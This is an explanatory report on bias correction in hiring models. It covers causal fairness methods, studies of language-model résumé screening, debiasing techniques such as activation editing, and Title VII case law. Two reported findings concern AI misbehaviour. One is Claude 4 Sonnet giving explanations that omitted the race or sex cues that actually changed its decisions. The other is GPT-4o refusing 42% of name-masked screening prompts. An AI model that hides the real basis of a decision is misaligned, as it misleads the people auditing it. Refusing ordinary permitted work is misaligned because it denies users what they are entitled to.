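where Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute and *a′* is any other value it could take. Both sides are conditional on the same *x* and *a* because they describe one person in two situations, not two people with similar records.

The calculation has three steps. Suppose Anna is an engineer with seven years' experience, and the manager gave her 64 and rejected her.

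1. **Abduction:** work out what is particular to Anna. The equations predict six years' experience for a woman, so her *u* is 1. They predict a mark of 20 + 35 + 10 = 65 for a female engineer with seven years' experience, so her *v* is −1.
2. **Action:** change S from 0 to 1, leaving *u* and *v* alone.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate. Her experience becomes 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 years, and her mark becomes 20 + 45 + 10 + 4 − 1 = 78.

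Anna would have got the job if she had been a man, so a developer could change her label to "hired". This assumes that, as a man, she would still have chosen engineering.

Kusner and colleagues use the same steps to build a new model instead of new labels. They prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, such as *u*. Anna and a man with nine years' experience both have a *u* of 1, so the model would treat them as equally experienced. Feature repair also compares people with others of their own sex, but it does so for every feature, whereas with a causal graph, any feature that sex did not affect can stay unchanged.

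Switching an applicant's sex shows how the manager would have treated a man, but a fair manager may not have treated anyone that way. If the gap in the managers example came from favouritism towards unqualified men, treating the 200 rejected women as men would give all of them jobs they were not qualified for.

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex. They believed that race and sex had affected all the scores and grades, so their fair models could not use the scores or earlier grades directly. One fair model inferred each student's unrecorded "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The other used the differences between a student's actual results and the results predicted from race and sex.

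| Model | Typical error in predicted grades |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Differences from predicted results (fair) | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge (fair) | 0.929 |

The fair models were slightly less accurate, but the researchers measured accuracy against first-year grades that they considered biased. They also checked the two ordinary models by simulating students and switching their race or sex. Switching race changed the predictions, while switching sex made little difference. The simulation used the equations of the knowledge model, so the check's reliability depends on how accurate those equations are.

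### Blocking only the unfair routes

Changing an applicant's sex in a causal model also changes whatever sex influences, including some things an employer or college may be entitled to consider. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Within departments, though, women did about as well as men or slightly better. A larger share of women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Whether the overall gap was unfair depends on whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through choice of department.

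*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as the effect of a protected attribute along particular paths in the causal graph. If only the direct path from sex to the mark is unfair, the correction leaves Anna's experience at seven years, and her corrected mark of 68 is still below the cut-off. If the path through experience is also unfair, her corrected mark is 78 and she gets the job. Her corrected label therefore depends on whether an employer may count the effects of raising children against women.

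Nabi and Shpitser give the example of an agency hiring construction workers. They consider it unfair for gender to affect the decision directly or through an applicant's number of children, but reasonable for it to affect the decision through a strength test. The same test would be hard to justify for accountants. They call the choice of which routes to allow a "domain specific issue". In employment law, the direct route resembles disparate treatment, and business necessity might protect a route through a job-related feature. But Title VII contains no list of permitted routes, and an employer that writes its own list has an interest in including many.

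Nabi and Shpitser train a fair model by finding the best fit to the data that keeps the effect along the unfair routes close to zero. On the Census Income data, they treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. They estimated that a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if those routes had operated as they do for men. Holding that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Leaving sex out of the model kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the effect. Some of the effect may come from how the data were recorded. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) report in *Capuchin* that the income column gives household income for married people, and that more of the men in the file are married.

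### Repairing the database

Salimi and colleagues apply causal reasoning to the training records. Their system, Capuchin, does not need a complete causal graph. The user sorts the features into admissible ones, through which sex is allowed to influence the decision, and inadmissible ones. Capuchin then adds and deletes records until, among people with the same admissible features, the decision is unrelated to sex or to any inadmissible feature.

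Suppose field and experience are admissible, and the company's file contains 40 men and 40 women who match on both. The company hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. One of Capuchin's repair methods keeps the total at 40 hires but changes the split to 20 men and 20 women. This is the same as applying Kamiran and Calders's reweighing formula separately to each set of matching applicants, so the repaired rate is again too low if a fair manager would have hired 30 of each sex. The repair also leaves women's two-year gap in experience unchanged, because the user has declared experience admissible.

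Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Census Income data, treating marital status as inadmissible and features such as education, occupation and working hours as admissible. Their most flexible method removed almost half of the measured bias and reduced accuracy by only 1%. Most of the bias that remained favoured women. The result depends on which features the user treats as admissible. Anyone who thinks discrimination shaped women's occupations would call occupation inadmissible and measure a different bias.

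### Two graphs that fit the same file

Anna's corrected mark of 78 depends on the assumption that she has two years' less experience because she is a woman. But the gap in experience between men and women in the file could instead come from how the company recruits. It might find male applicants through a trade association full of experienced workers and female applicants at graduate fairs. Men and women in the wider population could then have equal experience. In the causal graph for this case, sex and experience both affect who applies, and there is no arrow from sex to experience.

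| | Sex affects experience | Sex and experience affect who applies |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience in the file (men / women) | 8 / 6 years | 8 / 6 years |
| Anna's experience if she were a man | 9 years | 7 years |
| Anna's mark if she were a man | 78 | 68 |
| Anna's corrected label | Hired | Rejected |

Both graphs can produce the same records, so the developer would have to find out how the company recruited. A computer can search the data for plausible graphs, but ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, and many imply the same statistical relationships.

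*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of causal graph can matter. The researchers created 1,000 artificial records, each with a protected attribute and two other features, and trained a model to predict a yes-or-no outcome from those two features. They then used an algorithm to infer possible graphs from 100 resampled copies of the training data. For each graph, they switched the protected attribute for records in the disadvantaged group and counted how many "no" predictions became "yes".

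| Assumption about the graph | Average share of "no" predictions that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–60% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 58% | 50–67% |
| The attribute does not directly affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0–7% |

These figures are for a logistic model, but two other types of model gave similar results. Depending on a single arrow in the causal graph, an auditor could find severe discrimination or almost none in the same model. Results on real court and census records varied less once the researchers required race, sex and age to come before the other features. That requirement is easy to defend, but the procedure also assumes no hidden causes.

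A hidden cause can change Anna's result even if every arrow in the developer's graph is right. Women may be more determined than men with the same experience, because they had to overcome more to get it. Suppose this extra determination earns women four more marks on average at interview, but the file does not record it. A true penalty of eight marks for being a woman would then look like a penalty of four. Removing the whole direct penalty would raise Anna's mark to 72 and get her the job, but the developer's estimate leaves her at 68.

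In such cases, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden cause, calculating limits on the unfair effect, or blocking a larger set of routes whose effect can be estimated. They object to deleting arrows just to make the calculation work, which they call "redefining success". When the arrows are uncertain, *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) uses only features known not to be effects of the protected attribute. This is safer, but a file may contain few such features, and Kusner and colleagues found none they could use in the law school data.

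Even a correct causal graph does not determine what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose 30% of women and 60% of men study engineering, and sex causes the difference. The chance that a woman who studied marketing would have chosen engineering as a man depends on how many of the women who chose engineering would also have chosen it as men. If all of them would have, then so would 30 of the other 70 in every 100 women, or 43%. If none of them would have, the figure is 60 of the 70, or 86%. No experiment can show which figure is right, because nobody makes the choice both as a woman and as a man.

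Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and advise treating any causal model as provisional. Salimi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining fairness in terms of effects on groups, which researchers can test using data. Kusner and colleagues reply that a zero average effect could hide strong discrimination against half the people and equally strong favouritism towards the rest.

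### Whether race and sex can be switched

The calculation for Anna resembles the legal test under Title VII. In a 2020 decision quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), the Supreme Court explained that judges applying this test should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this reasoning rests on a misunderstanding of what race is.

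Kohler-Hausmann objects that the test reduces race to the signs by which people recognise it, such as skin colour or a name. She is not objecting that nobody can change a person's race, since researchers can get round that by changing the name on a résumé. In her view, slavery, segregation and other social practices created racial categories and gave those signs their meaning. Race then affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so two applicants cannot be identical in all respects except race. She concludes that identifying discrimination requires an account of what makes up a racial category and a moral theory of fair treatment.

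*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. The Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of it, so it makes little sense to ask what effect the religion would have without that authority. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in our society. Asking how Berkeley would have treated women in a world without that association therefore does little to show whether it discriminated in this one.

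They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. A graph that treats sex as only a physical trait leaves out what makes sex discrimination wrong.

A developer could partly answer this objection by adding a term to the equations to represent that the manager values an engineering degree less when a woman holds it. But the extra term still treats sex and field as separate things. Path-specific methods, which block only some routes, do not avoid the objection either, because they still switch race at the top of the diagram, as Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

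In defense of causal methods, Kusner and colleagues regard switching race as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Changing the name on an application, for example, changes the race an employer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this focus on perceived race as the predominant view in research on causal inference.

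Mossé and colleagues think such replies do not go far enough and offer another. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, both the crimson and the red explain the pecking, even though the object could not become blue and stay crimson. Red is a more general description of the same colour. They argue that race can likewise be a general description of a set of physical and social features. On this view, race causes worse treatment if changing race, by changing some of those features, changes the outcome. Researchers must state which features they count as part of race, and others can then dispute the list.

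This is a good answer to the claim that causal models cannot represent race at all, but a developer cannot use it to decide which features to change. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing the right comparison still requires a moral judgement. The choice is easier when auditing a résumé than when reconstructing a career. The company could give its managers a copy of Anna's application with a man's name and see whether the mark went up. That would be evidence about the direct penalty, but not about how much experience she would have had as a man.

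## Screening with language models, whose training data cannot be checked record by record

An employer can now screen résumés with software without training its own model. It can give a job description and a résumé to a general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask for a score or a yes-or-no answer. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do this without adapting the model. Relabelling, reweighing and feature repair all need a file in which each row describes an applicant and a decision, and nobody has such a file for a general language model.

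### Where the bias could come from

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can introduce bias. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. Much of that text comes from the web and contains stereotypes. In post-training, also called alignment, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on people's judgements about which answers are better. The people who write and rate the answers may favour or penalise a group. An employer or vendor may then fine-tune the model, or train it further on its own records, and an employer's records may contain tainted labels.

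The employer has only the fine-tuning data. If the company in the managers example fine-tuned a language model on its 2,000 records, training would push the scores of qualified women below those of qualified men, as it did for a smaller model. The company could relabel or reweigh those records, under the same assumptions as before. It could not do the same with the data from earlier training stages, because most developers do not release it.

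Open training data would be of limited help. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models, and only the Olmo-3 family had fully open training data. They examined 110,295 safety-related examples from its post-training and found that 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. This imbalance may help explain why models treat the groups differently, but it doesn't identify any hiring decision that a developer could correct.

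### The résumé experiments

Researchers therefore test the finished model. They borrow the method of résumé audits, changing a name or some other sign of race or sex.

In an early study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They put names associated with Black or White men or women on 554 résumés, compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When Black men's names were compared with White men's, the White names had the advantage every time.

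The result for race depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. To reflect the US population, they had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was, in which case applicants with rare names would still have ranked lower.

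Later experiments mostly used chat models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen of them 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, larger than the 1.6-point gap among human employers that Gao and colleagues take from Kline and colleagues' audit, after adjustment for employer and occupation. None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names, and most favoured Black or female ones.

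| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Male minus female (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But they tested only one model from 2023, so their results can't show how other models from that year behaved. The newest model they tested came out in April 2026, so an employer using a later one would need to test it.

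Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status outright. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, across 177 occupations. After adjusting for qualifications, the post-trained models picked women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. A 13% advantage means that a model choosing between an equally qualified man and woman picks the woman about 53 times in 100.

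To find the source of this effect, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions. Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage of disabled candidates. They conclude that alignment causes most of the effect. However, the pre-trained versions hardly responded to qualifications either, and post-training increased the weight given to qualifications by 235–352%, so part of the change probably came from the models learning to do the task at all.

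Other experiments have found different biases. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised Singaporean résumés by adding languages, hobbies and activities typical of particular groups, and found that models favoured résumés with the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar paid to men.

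### Why the designs disagree

The experiments differed in both the models they used and the questions they asked. A model forced to choose between two equally good résumés will always pick one, even if it has no preference. Suppose a model always picks the first résumé, and women's résumés come first in 60 of 100 pairs. It will pick 60 women and 40 men, a ratio of 0.67 that has nothing to do with sex. In 41,717 paired comparisons, *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 through position and format effects, not genuine bias. Randomising the order prevents position from favouring one group, but a strong preference for the first résumé can still hide a small effect of race or sex.

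Castleman and colleagues let nine models decline to choose between job candidates. When two software engineers were equally qualified, GPT-5 correctly declined 98% of the time and Gemma 3 12B only 37%. When an award or membership made the candidates' group explicit, the models on average wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of equally qualified pairs, compared with 24% for the other groups. When the models had to choose, most picked White men least often, while GPT-5 chose nearly evenly among the groups. The pattern was weaker or reversed for a sales job that required German.

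Results also depend on how researchers signal a group. A name can suggest age or class as well as the group being tested, and stating someone's race may trigger what a model learned about discrimination in post-training. A list of languages and hobbies may not, which could be why Tan and colleagues found a more traditional bias. Their experiment also concerned Singapore, where the groups and stereotypes differ from those in the United States.

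Comparing two groups only with each other can hide an effect on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Averages can also hide effects on individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing the name moved some scores at the extremes even where the gap between groups disappeared. Some of this may be general instability. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval models were about as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or sex as to demographic ones.

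Most of the evidence on recent chat models and American-style résumés points to a small preference for women and Black applicants when a name or an explicit statement reveals the group. This evidence isn't enough to predict which groups a tool will favor if nobody has tested it with the employer's own jobs and prompts.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore race and sex. This leaves the information in the résumé and relies on the model to follow the instruction. Earlier researchers found that the instruction worked, but they used short, simple prompts.

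In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four instructions against bias on 111 real information technology résumés, using names and pronouns to signal race and sex. In a simple setting, the gaps in interview rates almost vanished. They then kept the instructions but added details a real employer would include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6–9 points. Gaps for sex were generally smaller and favoured women.

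Meta's text contained passages about diversity, which might have prompted the models to favour minority candidates. But the gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. Asking the models to give reasons before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Employers therefore can't assume that an instruction will still work after they edit the rest of the prompt.

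Reading the model's explanations wouldn't reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either. It cited experience in government work as a reason to accept "Tamika Williams" and as a reason to reject "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested a Japanese-language instruction on five models, using 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Without the instruction, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with men's names. The instruction reduced the standardised gap by about a quarter for GPT-4o and slightly increased it for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper concluded that the instruction made no meaningful difference overall.

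### Masking names

An employer can also remove the name before the model reads the résumé. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a filter that replaced every name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women almost disappeared. This result was almost inevitable because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so the filter made them identical. The experiment shows that the filter finds names, but not that a real woman's résumé would score the same as a real man's. The filter also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42% of the masked prompts.

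Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides names. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a model could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped it infer gender. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. In the Meta setting, the open models they tested favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but removing the models' internal information about race reduced the gap, so race probably accounts for much of it.

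Rewriting the résumé may not remove the clues either. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that language models had written from anonymised profiles. Gender could still be inferred even after gender-neutral rewriting, partly because German job titles often have masculine and feminine forms. An employer could also delete languages and colleges, but may need some of that information, for example when a hospital is hiring a nurse who must speak Mandarin.

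### Further training

Further training can change how a model responds to names in every prompt, so the employer doesn't have to rely on an instruction. A developer could, for example, train a model on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and penalise any difference in score. The experiments on commercial models suggest that training can change the gap substantially, though it doesn't always eliminate it. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61 points, and then to no significant gap. Gao and colleagues think successive changes in alignment explain this, but their experiment didn't isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues' matched pairs are better evidence that post-training matters, and there it increased the gaps.

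In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model to rewrite job descriptions so that a matching system would suggest more diverse candidates. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This may widen the pool of candidates, but it does not change how résumés are scored later.

A developer can train a language model to give identical résumés equal scores without knowing who is qualified. But to teach the model how much a career break or a foreign degree should count, the developer needs examples of correct decisions. If the company's managers supply those examples, fine-tuning can reintroduce their prejudice.

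### Editing the model's activations

As a model reads a résumé, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and sex from these numbers. Slightly simplified, their method for race has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group at every layer of the model.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the activations differ by race.
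3. Find *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move each activation *v* to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here *v·u* is the position of *v* along the direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v = (4, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the position is 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. If *b* is 5, the edit subtracts 1.4 times *u*, giving (3.16, 3.88). The edit moves every résumé to position 5 along this direction and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. The edit for sex uses a separate direction.

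Across four open models, this reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all. It also reduced the gap between the colleges, although the texts used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, using a different editing method, roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

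The edit can also change decisions for reasons that have little to do with bias. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising everyone to the favoured group's rate would add only half of each gap to the overall rate, and the average gaps they report are at most 12 points for both race and sex, so the edit probably made this model more lenient in general.

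A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the information has gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used several methods to switch the gender represented in the activations of Llama-2-7B, then trained new classifiers to recover the original gender. The classifiers scored 78.1% on the untouched activations and 89–99% after the existing methods were applied, so those methods made the original gender easier to detect. A new method reduced the score to 63.3%, but the activations then predicted a person's profession less accurately. All these methods pushed activations towards the other gender, whereas Karvonen and Marks moved them to a midpoint, so the figures don't directly apply to Karvonen and Marks's method.

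These edits require access to the model's internal workings, so an employer that uses a model only through its developer's online service can't make them. Even when the edits work, they don't give a woman the experience she would have had if earlier employers had treated her fairly.

### Equal scores and unequal selection

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model advances everyone with at least six years of unbroken experience. Sixty men and 36 women qualify, so women's selection rate is 60% of men's, well below the four-fifths threshold. Swapping the names on the résumés would not change any result, so a name-swap test would not detect the disparate impact.

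The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a model advances 40% of résumés with men's names and 38% of the same résumés with women's names, it responds to sex, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.95. A name swap comes closer to testing for disparate treatment, since it holds qualifications constant. Disparate impact depends on the actual applicants, whose schooling, experience and addresses often differ between groups.

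Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to represent those differences in *PopResume*. They used US population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, keeping realistic relationships between race, sex, education, experience, names and location. They then divided each gap in scores into an effect through education and experience, an effect through names and addresses, and a remaining direct effect. In 6 of 120 tests, a direct effect and an opposite indirect effect almost cancelled out, so the overall gap looked negligible. In 53 tests, the effect through education and experience and the effect through names and addresses were both significant.

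Yu and colleagues treat effects that pass through education and experience as potentially defensible under business necessity. But the company in *Griggs* lost over a diploma requirement, so an employer would still have to show that the model's use of education was related to the job. They also found direct effects in 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé did not state race or sex and had no photograph. The model could infer race or sex only from the rest of the résumé, so some of the "direct" effect probably came from details of names that their broad categories missed.

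The first step of a disparate-impact claim requires ratios calculated from real applicants, which name-swap tests can't supply. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a study by the recruitment software company Eightfold, used about 10,000 recent pairs of candidates and jobs. It reports that the lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with Eightfold's own model and 0.809 or less with the best general models. For combinations of race and gender, the figures were 0.906 and 0.773. Eightfold has an obvious interest in this comparison, and the ratios don't show whether the gaps came from names, proxies or qualifications.

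Small samples make impact ratios unreliable. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes how Prasanna Tambe and colleagues found theirs too imprecise for strong conclusions and turned to swapping names and pronouns. This test was more sensitive, but it measured whether those changes affected the model's output, while impact ratios compare outcomes across groups.

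Combining results from different jobs can hide a real gap, just as it created a false one in the earlier example of two employers. Suppose a model advances 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. Each job has a ratio of 0.60, but the combined rates are both 40%. Stanford researchers studying a hiring tool from pymetrics avoided this by applying the four-fifths rule to each position separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their group. Pymetrics is known for assessing applicants with short games, so these figures don't describe language models. But combining jobs can hide gaps in language models' results too, and Fortune (2026) reports that New York City's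 guidance appears to tell auditors to combine them.

Past hiring decisions may be biased, so they can't be used to test whether a model's choices are related to the job. Castleman and colleagues wrote pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and up to three more, so the correct choice didn't depend on any manager's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in about 96% of pairs. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B did so only about half the time, mostly because it declined to choose. The method works only for pairs in which one candidate is plainly better. When one applicant has more experience and the other a better degree, someone still has to decide which matters more for the job.

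## Whether cleaning the data is itself unlawful discrimination

Most methods for correcting hiring data use race or sex. Relabelling changes some women's records from rejected to hired and some men's from hired to rejected, reweighing gives a hired woman more weight than a hired man, and feature repair ranks each sex separately. Title VII forbids an employer to treat any individual worse because of race or sex, and it has no exception for good intentions. An applicant who loses a job because of a correction might therefore have a claim of disparate treatment.

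Suppose the company in the managers example has 400 vacancies. With the model trained on the original records, it hires 400 men. After relabelling, all 800 qualified applicants have the same score, and if the company breaks ties at random, it hires about 200 men and 200 women. About 200 men therefore miss out on jobs they would have got under the old model, and they could argue that the company changed the records because of sex. The company could reply that the old model scored them higher than the women only because managers had turned women away. The leading case on this kind of conflict concerns a fire department.

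### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop and run them. The consultants interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and surveyed most of them about their work. At every stage they oversampled minority firefighters so that the exams would not favour white candidates by accident.

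| Candidates who passed | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. Only ten candidates, all white, were eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies, and only nine, seven white and two Hispanic, for the seven captain vacancies. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city discarded the results, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted sued.

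The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in 2009 by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, started from the premise that the city had acted because of race, since it rejected the exam results because of the race of the candidates who had done well. In his view, the city's wish to avoid a disparate-impact suit might excuse the discrimination but did not change the fact that it had discriminated.

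Kennedy rejected the firefighters' argument that avoiding disparate impact could never excuse race-based action, because Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination and the Court had to give effect to both. He also would not require an employer to be in actual violation of the law before it acted, because that would bring voluntary compliance to "a near standstill". But he thought the city's test, good faith, was too weak because employers could throw out lawful exams at the first hint of a racial gap, or to get the racial balance they preferred. The majority borrowed a standard from constitutional cases about government programmes to remedy past discrimination. An employer that takes race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability must have a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable.

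The pass rates alone did not meet that standard. Black candidates for lieutenant passed at about 54% of the white rate, well under four-fifths, but this established only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it would have been refusing an equally valid alternative with less impact. It had no strong evidence of either, and it never asked the consultants for the technical report on the exams that its contract provided for. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, would have asked only whether the city had good cause for its decision.

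Kennedy added that Title VII lets an employer consider, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Many of New Haven's candidates had studied for months under rules the city had announced, and the city threw out the results only after it saw how they differed by race. Kennedy left open whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution.

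Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court had merely postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate-impact law is constitutional. If the federal government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not require employers to do so, and disparate-impact law often requires them to examine the racial results of their policies and act on those results. He doubted that the law could be justified as only a tool for detecting hidden intentional discrimination, because the statute gives no defence to an employer that can prove its motives were pure.

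### The ban on adjusting test scores

The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which codified the disparate-impact test, also explicitly bans one kind of correction. It makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)).

The statute's main target was race norming. Public employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a federal test, to refer job seekers to employers, and many converted each raw score into a percentile within the person's own racial or ethnic group. A Black and a white applicant with the same raw score could therefore get different percentiles. A National Academies committee recommended keeping some form of score adjustment, partly because of its technical analysis of the data. Congress banned the practice anyway,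 and the statute has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate.

Full feature repair is nearly the same calculation, and it can also give a man and a woman different scores for the same test result. If it is applied to current applicants' scores on an employment test, it looks like a clear violation.

*Ricci* shows that the ban can also reach formulas that don't mention race. New Haven weighted the written exam at 60% and the oral exam at 40%. A 30/70 split would have let it consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. The city also pointed to banding, which meant rounding scores to whole numbers and treating candidates with the same number as tied. It said banding would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. Either rule would have applied to every candidate alike. Kennedy wrote that adopting banding after seeing the results,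 to make minority scores appear higher, would have violated the ban, and that changing the split could well have done so.

The provision does not define an employment-related test. A timed assessment is clearly one. A model's score for a résumé might also count because it serves the same purpose, but an employer could argue that sorting applications is not testing anyone.

### Four corrections under these rules

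Relabelling changes old records, not current applicants' scores, so the ban on adjusting scores probably doesn't apply unless the labels are themselves test results. Disparate treatment is the bigger risk. Kamiran and Calders's method marks 100 qualified men as rejected because its formula sets that number, with no evidence that the company was wrong to hire any of them. It is hard to describe those changes as anything but decisions based on sex. A company that changed a woman's label because she had passed a blind-graded work sample would be in a much better position, especially if it had offered the same assessment to the men it rejected.

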